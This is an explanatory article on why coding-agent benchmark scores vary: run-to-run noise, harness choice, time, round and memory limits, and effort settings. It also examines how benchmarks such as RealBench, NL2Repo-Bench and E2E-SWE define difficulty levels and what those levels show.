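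The smaller the difference between two agents, the more runs an evaluator needs to detect it. For an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of d points at the 5% significance level, each agent needs about 15.7 × s²/d² runs, where s is the standard deviation between runs. If s is 1.5 points, the median that Bjarnason and colleagues found, each agent needs 2 runs to detect a difference of five points, 9 for two points and 36 for one. These figures are for 500 tasks. Scores on a smaller benchmark generally vary more between runs, so more runs are needed.

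A model's total score can stay steady across runs even when many individual task results change. In *AgentLens* (2026), the scores from five runs of one model had a standard deviation of 0.94 on a 100-point scale, but 16 of the 32 test scenarios passed in some runs and failed in others. In *WatchPoint* (2026), a web development benchmark, 11.5% of 980 tasks changed between pass and fail across two runs at temperature zero.

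Someone with a single task faces even more uncertainty. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) had agents improve a program that predicts flight delays, and ran each of six agent-model pairings 52 times. The typical spread between runs of one pairing was larger than the gap between the best and worst pairings' averages. Comparisons based on three runs put the weaker pairing ahead 28% to 44% of the time. This was one machine-learning task, so the percentages may not carry over to building repositories, but three runs of one project are a poor basis for choosing an agent.

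### The same model in different harnesses

*NL2Repo-Bench* found that the harness made almost no difference. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had an average test pass rate of 40.2% in Claude Code, 39.9% in OpenHands and 39.2% in Cursor, and the paper concludes that the model matters far more than the harness. In Zero2Repo, Yang and colleagues found larger differences, of up to three of the 17 tasks (18 percentage points).

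The two benchmarks use different scores, which may explain much of the disagreement. The next table gives both scores for the four models that Zero2Repo ran in two harnesses, with averages calculated from the published results.

| Model | Harnesses compared | Tasks solved | Solved in only one harness | Average test pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | Codex / OpenCode | 15 / 12 | 4 / 1 | 99.8% / 99.7% |
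| Claude Opus 5.5 | OpenCode / Claude Code | 14 / 11 | 3 / 0 | 99.6% / 99.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Claude Code / OpenCode | 10 / 9 | 2 / 1 | 99.3% / 99.1% |
| GPT-6 Sol | Codex / OpenCode | 9 / 6 | 3 / 0 | 91.2% / 93.9% |

For three of the four models, the average test pass rate differs by 0.2 points or less between harnesses, an even smaller gap than in NL2Repo-Bench. Most of their failures were near misses, so one or two tests can decide whether a task counts as solved. GPT-6 Sol solved three more tasks in Codex but had a lower average pass rate there, mainly because it passed only 30% of the tests on one task.

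Chance could also explain the gaps in tasks solved, because each combination had only one run per task. GPT-6 Astra's results differed between harnesses on five tasks, four of which it solved only with Codex and one only with OpenCode. If the harnesses were equally good, a split at least that uneven would happen 37.5% of the time. For Claude Opus 5.5, which had a three-to-none split, the figure is 25%. Combining the two GPT models gives a seven-to-one split in favour of Codex, and a split at least that uneven would happen about 7% of the time. The combined result is suggestive, but the grouping was chosen after the results were known.

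NL2Repo-Bench found a small overall difference between harnesses, but this doesn't prove that they are interchangeable, because larger differences within task categories largely cancel out in the average. On its ten web-development tasks, the same model averaged 56.9% in Claude Code and 37.3% in OpenHands, while OpenHands was ahead by almost seven points on system tools. These differences come from single runs, so some of them are probably noise.

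*GameASG-Bench* (2026), in which agents build whole games, shows more clearly how differences between harnesses can cancel out in the total. DeepSeek-V4-Flash solved 18 of 47 tasks in Claude Code and 18 in Codex, but only ten tasks were solved in both.

Larger studies find that the harness affects scores, but the effect depends on the model. In *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026), Qwen3.8-27B scored 8 to 9 points lower in OpenCode than in Claude Code or mini-SWE-agent, on a task set large enough to detect a difference of 5 points. With another model, OpenCode came first. The study also found that mini-SWE-agent lost attempts because it never shortens the record of its earlier steps. In 11 attempts on a set of 45 hard tasks, this record grew too long for the model to read. The two harnesses that summarise old steps lost at most one attempt this way.

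### Stopping too early and running out of time

NL2Repo-Bench's main experiments did not limit the number of rounds (a round is one action by the agent and the result it sees). In a separate experiment with Claude Sonnet 4.5, scores rose steadily as the limit increased from 50 rounds to 200 and hardly rose after that. Without a limit, the model used about 182 rounds on average, so a limit of 50 would have cut off most of those rounds.

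Other agents stopped even though no limit forced them to. In 84.5% of tasks, GPT-5 stopped without declaring itself finished, typically because it paused for the user to confirm that it should continue, and no user was there to reply. Its average score was 21.7%. A harness that automatically replied "continue" might have raised that score without any change to the model.

*NL2Repo-Bench* also reports that Qwen3-Thinking ended 49% of its tasks early, which the paper attributes to overconfidence. But the paper counts any run that the agent ends within 100 rounds as early, and short runs can be good. When Ding and colleagues ran Claude Fable 5 on the same benchmark in 2026, it averaged 53 rounds and had the second-highest number of full passes among 13 models.

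Zero2Repo limits each task to two hours instead of limiting rounds. GPT-6 Astra in Codex averaged 15 minutes per task, while Qwen3.8 Max averaged 104 minutes and hit the limit on ten tasks. Qwen3.8 Max might have solved more tasks with the four hours that E2E-SWE allows, but the results can't show how many. Unlike a limit on rounds, a time limit also penalises a model whose servers are slow on the day of the run.

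The amount of reasoning is another budget. Ding and colleagues ran Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on E2E-SWE at several effort settings, which control how much a model reasons before it acts. Both models solved more tasks at each step from "low" to "xhigh". At "max", Claude Opus 4.8 used considerably more tokens than at "xhigh" but solved no more tasks.

The E2E-SWE ranking mixes effort settings. Claude Opus 5 ran at "xhigh", but Claude Fable 5 ran at "high" because its replies often exceeded the providers' length limit at the higher setting. Their scores (67.7% and 65.3%) were therefore not measured at equal effort, and the 2.4-point gap is small compared with the standard errors.

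### Three ways to ask for a repository

RealBench has no agent harness, but the way the evaluator asks for the code still changes the score. Li and colleagues asked for a repository all at once, file by file, and file by file with retrieval. In the plain file-by-file procedure, a request includes none of the files already written. With retrieval, a request for `main.py` in `expenses` would include `reader.py` and `ledger.py`, which `main.py` should import.

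The table gives each model's test pass rate, averaged over the four difficulty levels.

| Model | All at once | File by file | With retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 19.4% | 15.8% | 19.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 16.6% | 17.5% | 18.1% |
| GPT-4o | 15.7% | 16.4% | 14.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 11.5% | 18.7% | 12.7% |
| Qwen3-235B | 11.5% | 19.5% | 5.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 7.8% | 10.1% | 11.7% |
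| Average | 13.7% | 16.3% | 13.7% |

Qwen3-235B ranked first with the file-by-file procedure and last with retrieval. DeepSeek-V3 ranked fifth with the file-by-file procedure but first with the other two. A ranking based on any one procedure would therefore reflect the procedure as much as the models. The best procedure also varied with repository size.

Showing a model the code it must connect to lowered the average, which seems odd. Li and colleagues attribute this to poor handling of long inputs and to the models' tendency to copy earlier code into new files. Both explanations are plausible for models from 2024 and 2025, but three of the six did at least slightly better with retrieval than file by file. With one attempt per repository, the smaller differences in the table may be noise.

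### Memory and other infrastructure

The machine that runs the agent can change the score too. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* describes running one Claude model in one harness on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line tasks, with six settings for memory and processing power. The score was 6 points higher with no cap than with a strict limit at the benchmark's recommended resources.

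Under the strict limit, 5.8% of attempts failed because of infrastructure errors, often when a brief spike in memory use caused the system to shut down the container. Tripling the limit cut these errors to 2.1% but did not change the score significantly, because most of the affected attempts would have failed anyway. Beyond that point, the extra memory made the benchmark easier. The score rose faster than the errors fell because the agent could now use approaches that needed more memory, such as installing large data-science libraries for a task it could also solve with a short program of its own.

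On SWE-bench, where tasks need less memory, raising memory to five times the baseline increased the score by only 1.54 points. Anthropic advises being sceptical of leaderboard gaps below 3 points unless the setups are documented and match. Terminal-Bench has since used the same method to set time, processor and memory limits for version 4.0, which has fewer timeouts and errors than version 3.0.

### What to report

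Evaluators should report each score with the exact model and effort setting, the harness and its version, and the limits on time, rounds and tokens. They should also state how many runs hit a limit or ended without a submission. For memory, Anthropic recommends giving both the amount guaranteed to the container and the amount at which the system shuts it down.

Readers also need the number of tasks, the number of runs per task, the spread between runs and a standard error that accounts for the choice of tasks. *EvoWeb* (2026), a web-development benchmark, gives standard deviations over three runs and states that they do not include uncertainty from its choice of 32 applications. Bjarnason and colleagues recommend adding pass@k (at least one success in k attempts) and pass^k (success in all k attempts), since one of their agents solved 34.4% of tasks on an average attempt, 52.9% at least once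 in five attempts and 15.5% all five times.

Results for each task are especially useful because they let readers compare two agents task by task. Zero2Repo publishes them, along with time, tokens and cost, but its leaderboard does not give harness versions.

Repeating a benchmark can be affordable. GPT-6 Astra's 17 runs in Codex cost about $81, so five rounds would cost roughly $400. The Terminal-Bench 2.1 leaderboard requires at least five attempts per task, according to *DeltaSelect* (2026). Attempting 85 different tasks once each would give a more precise score than attempting 17 tasks five times each, because adding tasks reduces the noise from the choice of tasks as well as the noise between runs. Yang and colleagues plan to add repeated runs and expand Zero2Repo to between 30 and 50 tasks. With 50 tasks, a single-run score of 88% would have a standard error of about 4.6 points.

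## Difficulty levels: how they are built and what they show

A single benchmark score combines results from easy and hard tasks. Two agents can each solve half the tasks, one by solving all the small projects and the other by solving some of every size. Benchmark builders therefore often sort tasks into difficulty levels and report a score for each. They grade tasks by the size of the reference code, the dependencies between its parts, the time a person would need, or how often agents succeed. The same task can receive a different level depending on which method they use.

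### Size of the reference code

RealBench and NL2Repo-Bench set their line-count levels as follows.

| Benchmark | Level | Lines of code | Projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| RealBench | 1 | Up to 500 | 14 |
| RealBench | 2 | 500 to 1,000 | 17 |
| RealBench | 3 | 1,000 to 2,000 | 20 |
| RealBench | 4 | 2,000 or more | 10 |
| NL2Repo-Bench | Easy | Up to 1,500 | 26 |
| NL2Repo-Bench | Medium | 1,500 to 4,000 | 46 |
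| NL2Repo-Bench | Hard | 4,000 or more | 32 |

Counting lines is easy and gives everyone the same answer, but it measures the original project, which may contain far more code than the task requires. Suppose `expenses` has 100 lines. If its developer added a 450-line table of currency names, it would move from Level 1 to Level 2 of RealBench but be barely more difficult to build. In E2E-SWE, the models' repositories were generally shorter than the originals, and Ding and colleagues found that the gap grew with the size of the original.

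A level can also cover a wide range of project sizes. *NL2Repo-Bench* accepted projects of 300 to 120,000 lines, so one project in its hard level could be thirty times as large as another. RealBench's Level 4 has no upper limit, but its ten projects average only 2,363 lines. At least nine of them must therefore have fewer than 4,000 lines, which makes them medium by NL2Repo-Bench's thresholds.

### Dependencies between parts

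A function may be harder to write if it relies on other code in the project. Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards more realistic evaluation of LLM-based code generation*, used this idea to grade the 400 tasks of their benchmark, HumanEvo. In each task, a model writes one function for an existing Python or Java project, and annotators assigned each function a dependency level:

- A standalone function uses only the language's built-in functions and standard libraries.
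- An intra-class function calls other functions in its own class, as a method `average(category)` in `Ledger` would if it called `total`.
- An inter-class function calls code elsewhere in the file or in other files, as the command handler in `main.py` does.

The table averages the scores of the seven models they tested, which date from 2024 or earlier.

| Dependency level | Python | Java |
|---|---|---|
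| Intra-class | 30.2% | 3.8% |
| Inter-class | 21.2% | 11.0% |

When a function's dependencies reached outside its class, all seven models did worse in Python but better in Java. The Java figures are based on very few successes, since GPT-4 solved about 3 of 61 intra-class functions and 18 of 113 inter-class ones. The functions in the two groups may also differ in length or subject. At least one of the published Python counts is wrong, because the three levels add up to 210 functions and there are only 200.

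In *DependEval*, Du, Liu and colleagues (2025) object that most difficulty ratings count only the files involved and ignore a project's internal structure. Their benchmark draws on 2,683 repositories in eight languages and has three tasks. In the first, the model orders files so that each comes after the ones it uses. For `expenses`, the correct order is `ledger.py`, `reader.py`, `main.py`. In the second, the model works out a project's file structure from a description. In the third, it adds a feature that affects several files.

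Du and colleagues grade the difficulty of the editing tasks by the length of the call chain, which runs from two to four files, each using the next. This still counts files, but only those related to the change.

The three tasks are described as progressively harder, and DeepSeek-V3's scores fit that description. Averaged over the eight languages, it scored 70% for ordering, 52% for structure and 42% for editing. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, however, scored 42%, 53% and 47%, so ordering was its weakest task. The percentages are hard to compare across tasks because ordering requires an exact match, structure gets partial credit for overlap with the correct dependency graph, and a language model rates the edits.

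### Estimated human time

For SWE-bench Verified, human annotators estimated how long an engineer would need for each task. *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (2026) gives the four bands: under 15 minutes, 15 minutes to an hour, one to four hours, and over four hours. Time can reflect difficulty that a line count misses, as when a one-line fix takes hours to find. But these are only estimates of human time, and agents may struggle with different things.

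*Beyond Resolution Rates* (2026) describes tasks in SWE-bench Verified that humans labeled easy and that need only small fixes, yet none of 19 agents solved them. The paper compares 12 unsolved tasks with 25 that every agent solved, all needing only small fixes. The best agent found the right file in all 12 unsolved tasks and edited it in 10.

Of the 90 features the paper compared between the two groups, five differed significantly, all related to the tests or the issue description. With 90 comparisons, though, four or five would pass the usual 5% threshold by chance. The difference in the number of test files changed is less likely to be due to chance, with an average of 1.58 for unsolved tasks and 1.00 for the other group (p = 0.003). Some of the 12 tasks may simply have unfair tests.

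### Solve rates and item response theory

The most direct way to grade a task's difficulty is to have agents try it. *DARE* (2026), a study of program repair, defines difficulty as the failure rate across several agents. This rate depends on which agents are tested. If half of a group of strong agents fail one task and half of a group of weak agents fail another, both tasks have a 50% failure rate, although the first is harder.

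Item response theory, which exam designers use for tests such as the SAT, corrects for this by estimating the ability of the test-takers and the difficulty of the questions together. Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Psychometrics*, apply it to coding agents. They start from its simplest form, the Rasch model:

P(agent i solves task j) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − βⱼ))

Here θᵢ is the agent's ability and βⱼ is the task's difficulty. An agent whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50% chance of success. Each extra point of ability multiplies the odds by e, or about 2.7. The table applies the formula to two invented agents and three invented tasks.

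| Task difficulty | Agent with ability 0 | Agent with ability 2 |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 73% | 95% |
| 1 | 27% | 73% |
| 3 | 5% | 27% |

Nobody knows these numbers in advance, so a program searches for the abilities and difficulties that best fit the record of which agents solved which tasks. In the example of the two groups, suppose the strong agents have ability 2 and the weak ones ability 0. The tasks then have difficulties of 2 and 0, and a strong agent has an 88% chance of solving the weak agents' task.

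The Rasch model assumes that tasks have the same order of difficulty for every agent, which seems to be partly true. *Continue or Restart?* (2026) compares two harnesses that ran Qwen3.5 on the same 7,102 tasks. Qwen3.5 solved 47.3% in SWE-agent and 33.2% in OpenHands, but the rank correlation between the tasks' solve rates was 0.67, where 1 would mean an identical order. Some of the disagreement may be noise from the limited number of runs. Since both harnesses used the same model, two different models might agree less.

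Ge and colleagues also treat an agent's ability as the sum of a part for the model and a part for the harness, which lets them combine leaderboards that tested different agents. They measure predictions by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen success received a higher predicted chance than a randomly chosen failure, so guessing scores 0.5. For new pairings of known models and harnesses on SWE-bench Verified, the AUC was 0.93, compared with 0.85 for a prediction based only on each task's average solve rate. Adding the parts assumes that a harness helps every model equally, which they warn may stop being true as developers train models for particular harnesses.

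Difficulty estimates can also make testing cheaper. A full run of SWE-bench Verified typically costs $350 to $500. An evaluator can instead choose tasks that the agent has about an even chance of solving, because those tasks give the most information about its ability. Ge and colleagues found that starting from the ability they predicted for an agent was as accurate as testing it on about ten random tasks. The advantage disappeared by about 40 tasks.

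Item response theory can't explain why a task is hard. All 18 combinations of model and harness failed Zero2Repo's navigation filter task, so the data show only that its difficulty is high, and any exact value would depend on the statistician's starting assumptions. The results would look the same whether the task was fair but beyond current agents or had a test that was impossible to pass. The basic model also handles only success or failure, so it would need to be extended to use partial scores like RealBench's.

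According to Ge and colleagues, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that difficulty estimated this way rises in proportion to the logarithm of the time people need for a task. That time therefore seems to predict, on average, how hard a task is for agents, despite exceptions like the 12 unsolved tasks.

### Which features predict failure

*What Makes Software Issue Resolution Tasks Difficult for Agents?* (Al-Haque and Johnson, 2026) is the largest of these studies, with 45,769 tasks from 1,553 repositories. One model, Qwen3-Coder-480B, had attempted each task about five times in OpenHands. It solved half the tasks on every attempt and failed every attempt at another third. Al-Haque and Johnson then trained a program to use 54 features of the correct fix, the repository and the wording of the request to predict whether at least one attempt would succeed.

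| Features used | AUC |
|---|---|
| Wording of the request | 0.599 |
| Repository | 0.839 |
| Correct fix | 0.846 |
| All three | 0.863 |

The most useful features for predicting difficulty were the number of lines the fix deletes, the number of separate places it edits and the distance between those places. Tasks with scattered edits were harder. The wording of the request added almost nothing once the other features were included.

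The repository result may be less general than it looks. Al-Haque and Johnson split the data by task, so tasks from one repository could be in both the training and the test data. With about 29 tasks per repository, the program could learn to identify a project from its file counts and predict that project's usual solve rate. Its predictions could then be accurate even if repository size had no effect on difficulty.

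*Harvesting SWE Benchmarks from Wild Vibe Coding Sessions* (2026) avoids this problem by comparing tasks within the same repository. It covers 239 tasks with 36 attempts each. Larger fixes still had lower solve rates, with a correlation of −0.42 for lines changed and −0.35 for files. The 61 tasks that no attempt solved had a median fix of 766 lines, compared with about 368 for the rest. Fix size is therefore a moderate predictor of difficulty for changes to existing code.

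The number of changed lines may partly reflect the kind of task. *RealSWE* (2026) reports that new features required 187 changed lines on average and bug fixes 82, and that every model did worse on the features. Adding a feature might be harder than fixing a bug even if both took the same number of lines.

The size at which agents fail also changes over time. In *SWE-bench Goes Live!* (2025), agents solved 48% of tasks whose fix changed fewer than five lines in one file, and none whose fix touched seven or more files. In the *Harvesting* study a year and a half later, the tasks that agents solved at least once had a median of seven files. The tasks and the number of attempts differ, so this comparison doesn't measure progress exactly, but agents can now solve some tasks of a size that they couldn't solve in 2025.

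Difficulty predictions also transfer poorly between benchmarks. Ge and colleagues trained a program to predict the difficulty of new tasks from the issue text, the fix, the tests and the repository. Its AUC was 0.84 on new tasks from SWE-bench Verified when it was trained on other tasks from that benchmark. Its AUC was at most 0.70 on SWE-bench Pro when it was trained only on other benchmarks.

All of this evidence comes from changes to existing projects. An agent that starts from an empty folder doesn't have to find the right place to edit, so scattered edits and large search spaces can't make its task harder in the same way. For agents that generate whole repositories, the main evidence is their scores at each difficulty level.

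### A steady fall in NL2Repo-Bench

In NL2Repo-Bench, the average test pass rate falls from easy to medium tasks and again from medium to hard for all 12 combinations of model and harness. The table shows three of them, all in OpenHands, and the average across all 12.

| Model | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 53.1% | 41.3% | 16.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 43.1% | 29.1% | 12.9% |
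| GPT-5 | 38.4% | 20.7% | 9.6% |
| Average of all 12 | 42.5% | 28.7% | 14.4% |

The paper concludes that this pattern confirms its levels capture "the intrinsic complexity" of building repositories. The levels clearly separate projects on which these agents scored well from those on which they scored badly. But all 12 combinations attempted the same 104 projects, so their agreement is much weaker evidence than 12 separate experiments would be. Anything else the larger projects have in common, such as less complete specifications, would also lower all 12 scores.

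### No steady fall in RealBench

RealBench's scores do not follow its difficulty levels. The table shows the average test pass rates of the six models alongside some features of the reference projects. Components are classes, methods and functions, and a standalone function or method depends on no other code.

| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Projects | 14 | 17 | 20 | 10 |
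| Lines of code, average | 259 | 846 | 1,338 | 2,363 |
| Files, average | 2.86 | 6.23 | 3.60 | 22.57 |
| Components, average | 15 | 44 | 45 | 96 |
| Standalone share | 71% | 37% | 45% | 26% |
| Test pass rate, all at once | 25.48% | 7.30% | 16.38% | 5.81% |
| Test pass rate, file by file | 21.79% | 6.33% | 23.88% | 13.36% |
| Test pass rate, with retrieval | 21.76% | 5.66% | 15.85% | 11.40% |

Models scored at least twice as high on Level 3 as on Level 2 with every method, although the Level 3 projects have more code. Each of the six models scored higher on Level 3 with all three methods. However, as in NL2Repo-Bench, all the models were tested on the same projects, so a few unusually hard projects or faulty test suites in Level 2 could have lowered every model's score on that level.

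The other features suggest why Level 3 might be easier. Its projects have about as many components as those in Level 2, but the components are spread over fewer files and more of them are standalone. A model writing a Level 3 project has longer functions to write but fewer connections to get right.

When models wrote everything at once, the levels ranked in the same order by score as by standalone share, with Level 1 highest, followed by Levels 3, 2 and 4. But standalone share does not explain the scores for the other methods. When models wrote file by file, Level 3 scored highest, and Level 4, which has the lowest standalone share, scored twice as high as Level 2.

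Even the match for the all-at-once scores is weak evidence. An unrelated feature would put the four levels in the same order by chance once in 24 tries, and it is easy to try several features. The number of files gives the same order as the standalone share, so the table can't show which of them matters, if either does. The figures are also averages over four groups of only 10 to 20 projects, so their standard errors are large. Correlating standalone share with test pass rate across all 61 projects would be a much better test.

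#### The headline figures

Li and colleagues summarise the results as a drop in test pass rates from over 40% on repositories with fewer than 500 lines to under 15% on those with more than 2,000. The 40% is not typical of Level 1, where the average is at most 25.48%. Only DeepSeek-V3 exceeded 40% there, with 43.13% when it wrote everything at once and 41.85% with retrieval.

The summary fits the best all-at-once scores at Levels 1 and 4, but those scores come from different models. DeepSeek-V3 scored 43.13% on the small projects at Level 1, and Claude Sonnet 4 scored 14.30% on the large ones at Level 4. DeepSeek-V3's all-at-once score fell to 2.21% at Level 4, while its file-by-file score fell only from 17.18% to 14.62%. Claude Sonnet 4 with retrieval reached 21.33% at Level 4, so not every result there was under 15%. The summary also omits the rise in scores from Level 2 to Level 3, which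 is the strongest reason to doubt that size alone explains the scores.

#### Does the best method depend on size?

Li and colleagues also use the levels to recommend generating a repository all at once if it has fewer than 1,000 lines and file by file if it is larger. The advice for larger repositories is well supported within RealBench, because all six models did better file by file at both Level 3 and Level 4.

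The evidence for the advice on smaller projects is much weaker. At Level 2, the average difference was one point. At Level 1 it was 3.7 points, but this was entirely due to DeepSeek-V3, which scored 26 points higher when it wrote everything at once. The other five models averaged 22.0% all at once and 22.7% file by file. Current coding agents can write files in any order and run them along the way, so neither recommendation necessarily applies to them.

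### What changes along with size

Larger reference projects usually have more tests. RealBench averages 22 tests per project at Level 1, 33 at Level 2, 52 at Level 3 and 93 at Level 4. Extra tests don't automatically lower the test pass rate, because each test counts for less. They do make full resolution harder, since it requires passing every test, so when levels are based on size, the full-resolution score would probably drop more sharply from level to level than the test pass rate.

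Line coverage falls as RealBench's projects grow, which could make the large ones look easier than they are.

Larger projects also have larger specifications. RealBench's class diagrams describe about 15 components for a Level 1 project and 96 for a Level 4 project. NL2Repo-Bench's specifications must describe every function that the tests use, so larger libraries tend to need longer documents. A model can fail on a large project because it overlooked a requirement, even if it could have written the code.

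Levels may also differ in the kinds of software they contain. In NL2Repo-Bench, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in Claude Code averaged 59.8% on utility libraries and 19.7% on machine-learning projects, a gap of 40 points, compared with 27 between the benchmark's easy and hard levels. If the machine-learning projects are also among the largest, part of the apparent effect of size is due to subject, or the reverse. RealBench's 61 projects cover 20 subject areas, so its ten Level 4 projects can't include all 20 areas.

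A researcher could separate size from these other causes by building small and large versions of the same project. The smallest version of `expenses` might only add up totals, while larger ones also handled budgets, several currencies and shared accounts. If the specifications were equally detailed and every version included the same tests of the totals, lower scores on those tests in the larger versions would be much better evidence that size itself makes the work harder.

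### Larger projects with higher scores

Comparing E2E-SWE with NL2Repo-Bench gives another reason not to treat size as difficulty. The median reference repository has 7,360 lines in E2E-SWE and between 1,500 and 4,000 in NL2Repo-Bench. The table gives the full-resolution scores that Ding and colleagues report for all 13 models. Each model ran with the same harness and effort settings on both benchmarks.

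| Model | E2E-SWE, tasks solved | NL2Repo-Bench, tasks solved | E2E-SWE, tokens written per task | NL2Repo-Bench, tokens written per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 67.7% | 22.1% | 263,200 | 184,600 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 65.3% | 19.2% | 175,100 | 165,300 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 61.2% | 7.7% | 92,600 | 95,700 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 51.9% | 13.5% | 208,500 | 158,700 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 51.8% | 8.7% | 116,700 | 100,600 |
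| GPT-5.5 | 46.1% | 12.5% | 117,900 | 74,200 |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 45.2% | 9.6% | 157,000 | 88,900 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 43.1% | 13.5% | 231,000 | 171,400 |
| Kimi K3 | 42.3% | 14.4% | 170,600 | 135,400 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 36.7% | 8.7% | 165,800 | 134,400 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 22.6% | 8.7% | 120,400 | 68,500 |
| GLM-5.2 | 22.2% | 9.6% | 191,400 | 134,400 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 11.7% | 8.7% | 114,500 | 87,100 |

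Every model solved a larger share of E2E-SWE than of NL2Repo-Bench, although the projects in E2E-SWE are bigger. All models except GPT-5.6 Sol also wrote more tokens on E2E-SWE. Unfair tests remain the most likely main reason for the low NL2Repo-Bench scores.

In E2E-SWE, writing more didn't reliably produce better results. Counting both reasoning and code, GPT-5.6 Sol wrote the fewest tokens and came third, while GLM-5.2 wrote twice as many and came second to last. Within each model's results, Ding and colleagues found no strong relationship between a repository's size and whether it passed. Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 5 wrote repositories of similar size, but Sonnet 5 solved nearly twice as many tasks.

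That finding concerns the size of the generated code, so it doesn't show that large reference projects are as easy to rebuild as small ones. A short generated repository might be a compact solution to a large task or an unfinished attempt at a small one. Grouping E2E-SWE solve rates by the size of the reference project would show more directly whether larger projects are harder to rebuild.

### Using levels and low scores

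Difficulty levels work best for comparing agents on the same tasks. If one agent passes 25% of the tests in NL2Repo-Bench's hard level and another passes 10%, the comparison is fair regardless of what makes those projects hard. Al-Haque and Johnson recommend reporting results by difficulty because an agent that improves only on easy tasks has made a different kind of progress from one that improves on hard ones.

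A label such as "hard" or "Level 4" doesn't transfer to another benchmark or to a developer's own project. For example, a developer planning a 3,000-line tool can't estimate its chance of success from the NL2Repo-Bench results for medium tasks. Results for similar software, with a similarly detailed specification and the same rule for success, would be a better guide, even if those projects had twice as many lines.

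A low score is good evidence that a particular agent passed few of a particular set of tests. Readers can treat it as a limit on what models can build only if they also know that the tasks are solvable and the agent had enough time. It also helps to check whether models that do well on other benchmarks do better on this one, which they barely do on NL2Repo-Bench. The date of a score matters too, since ProgramBench's first scores of zero lasted only about a week.
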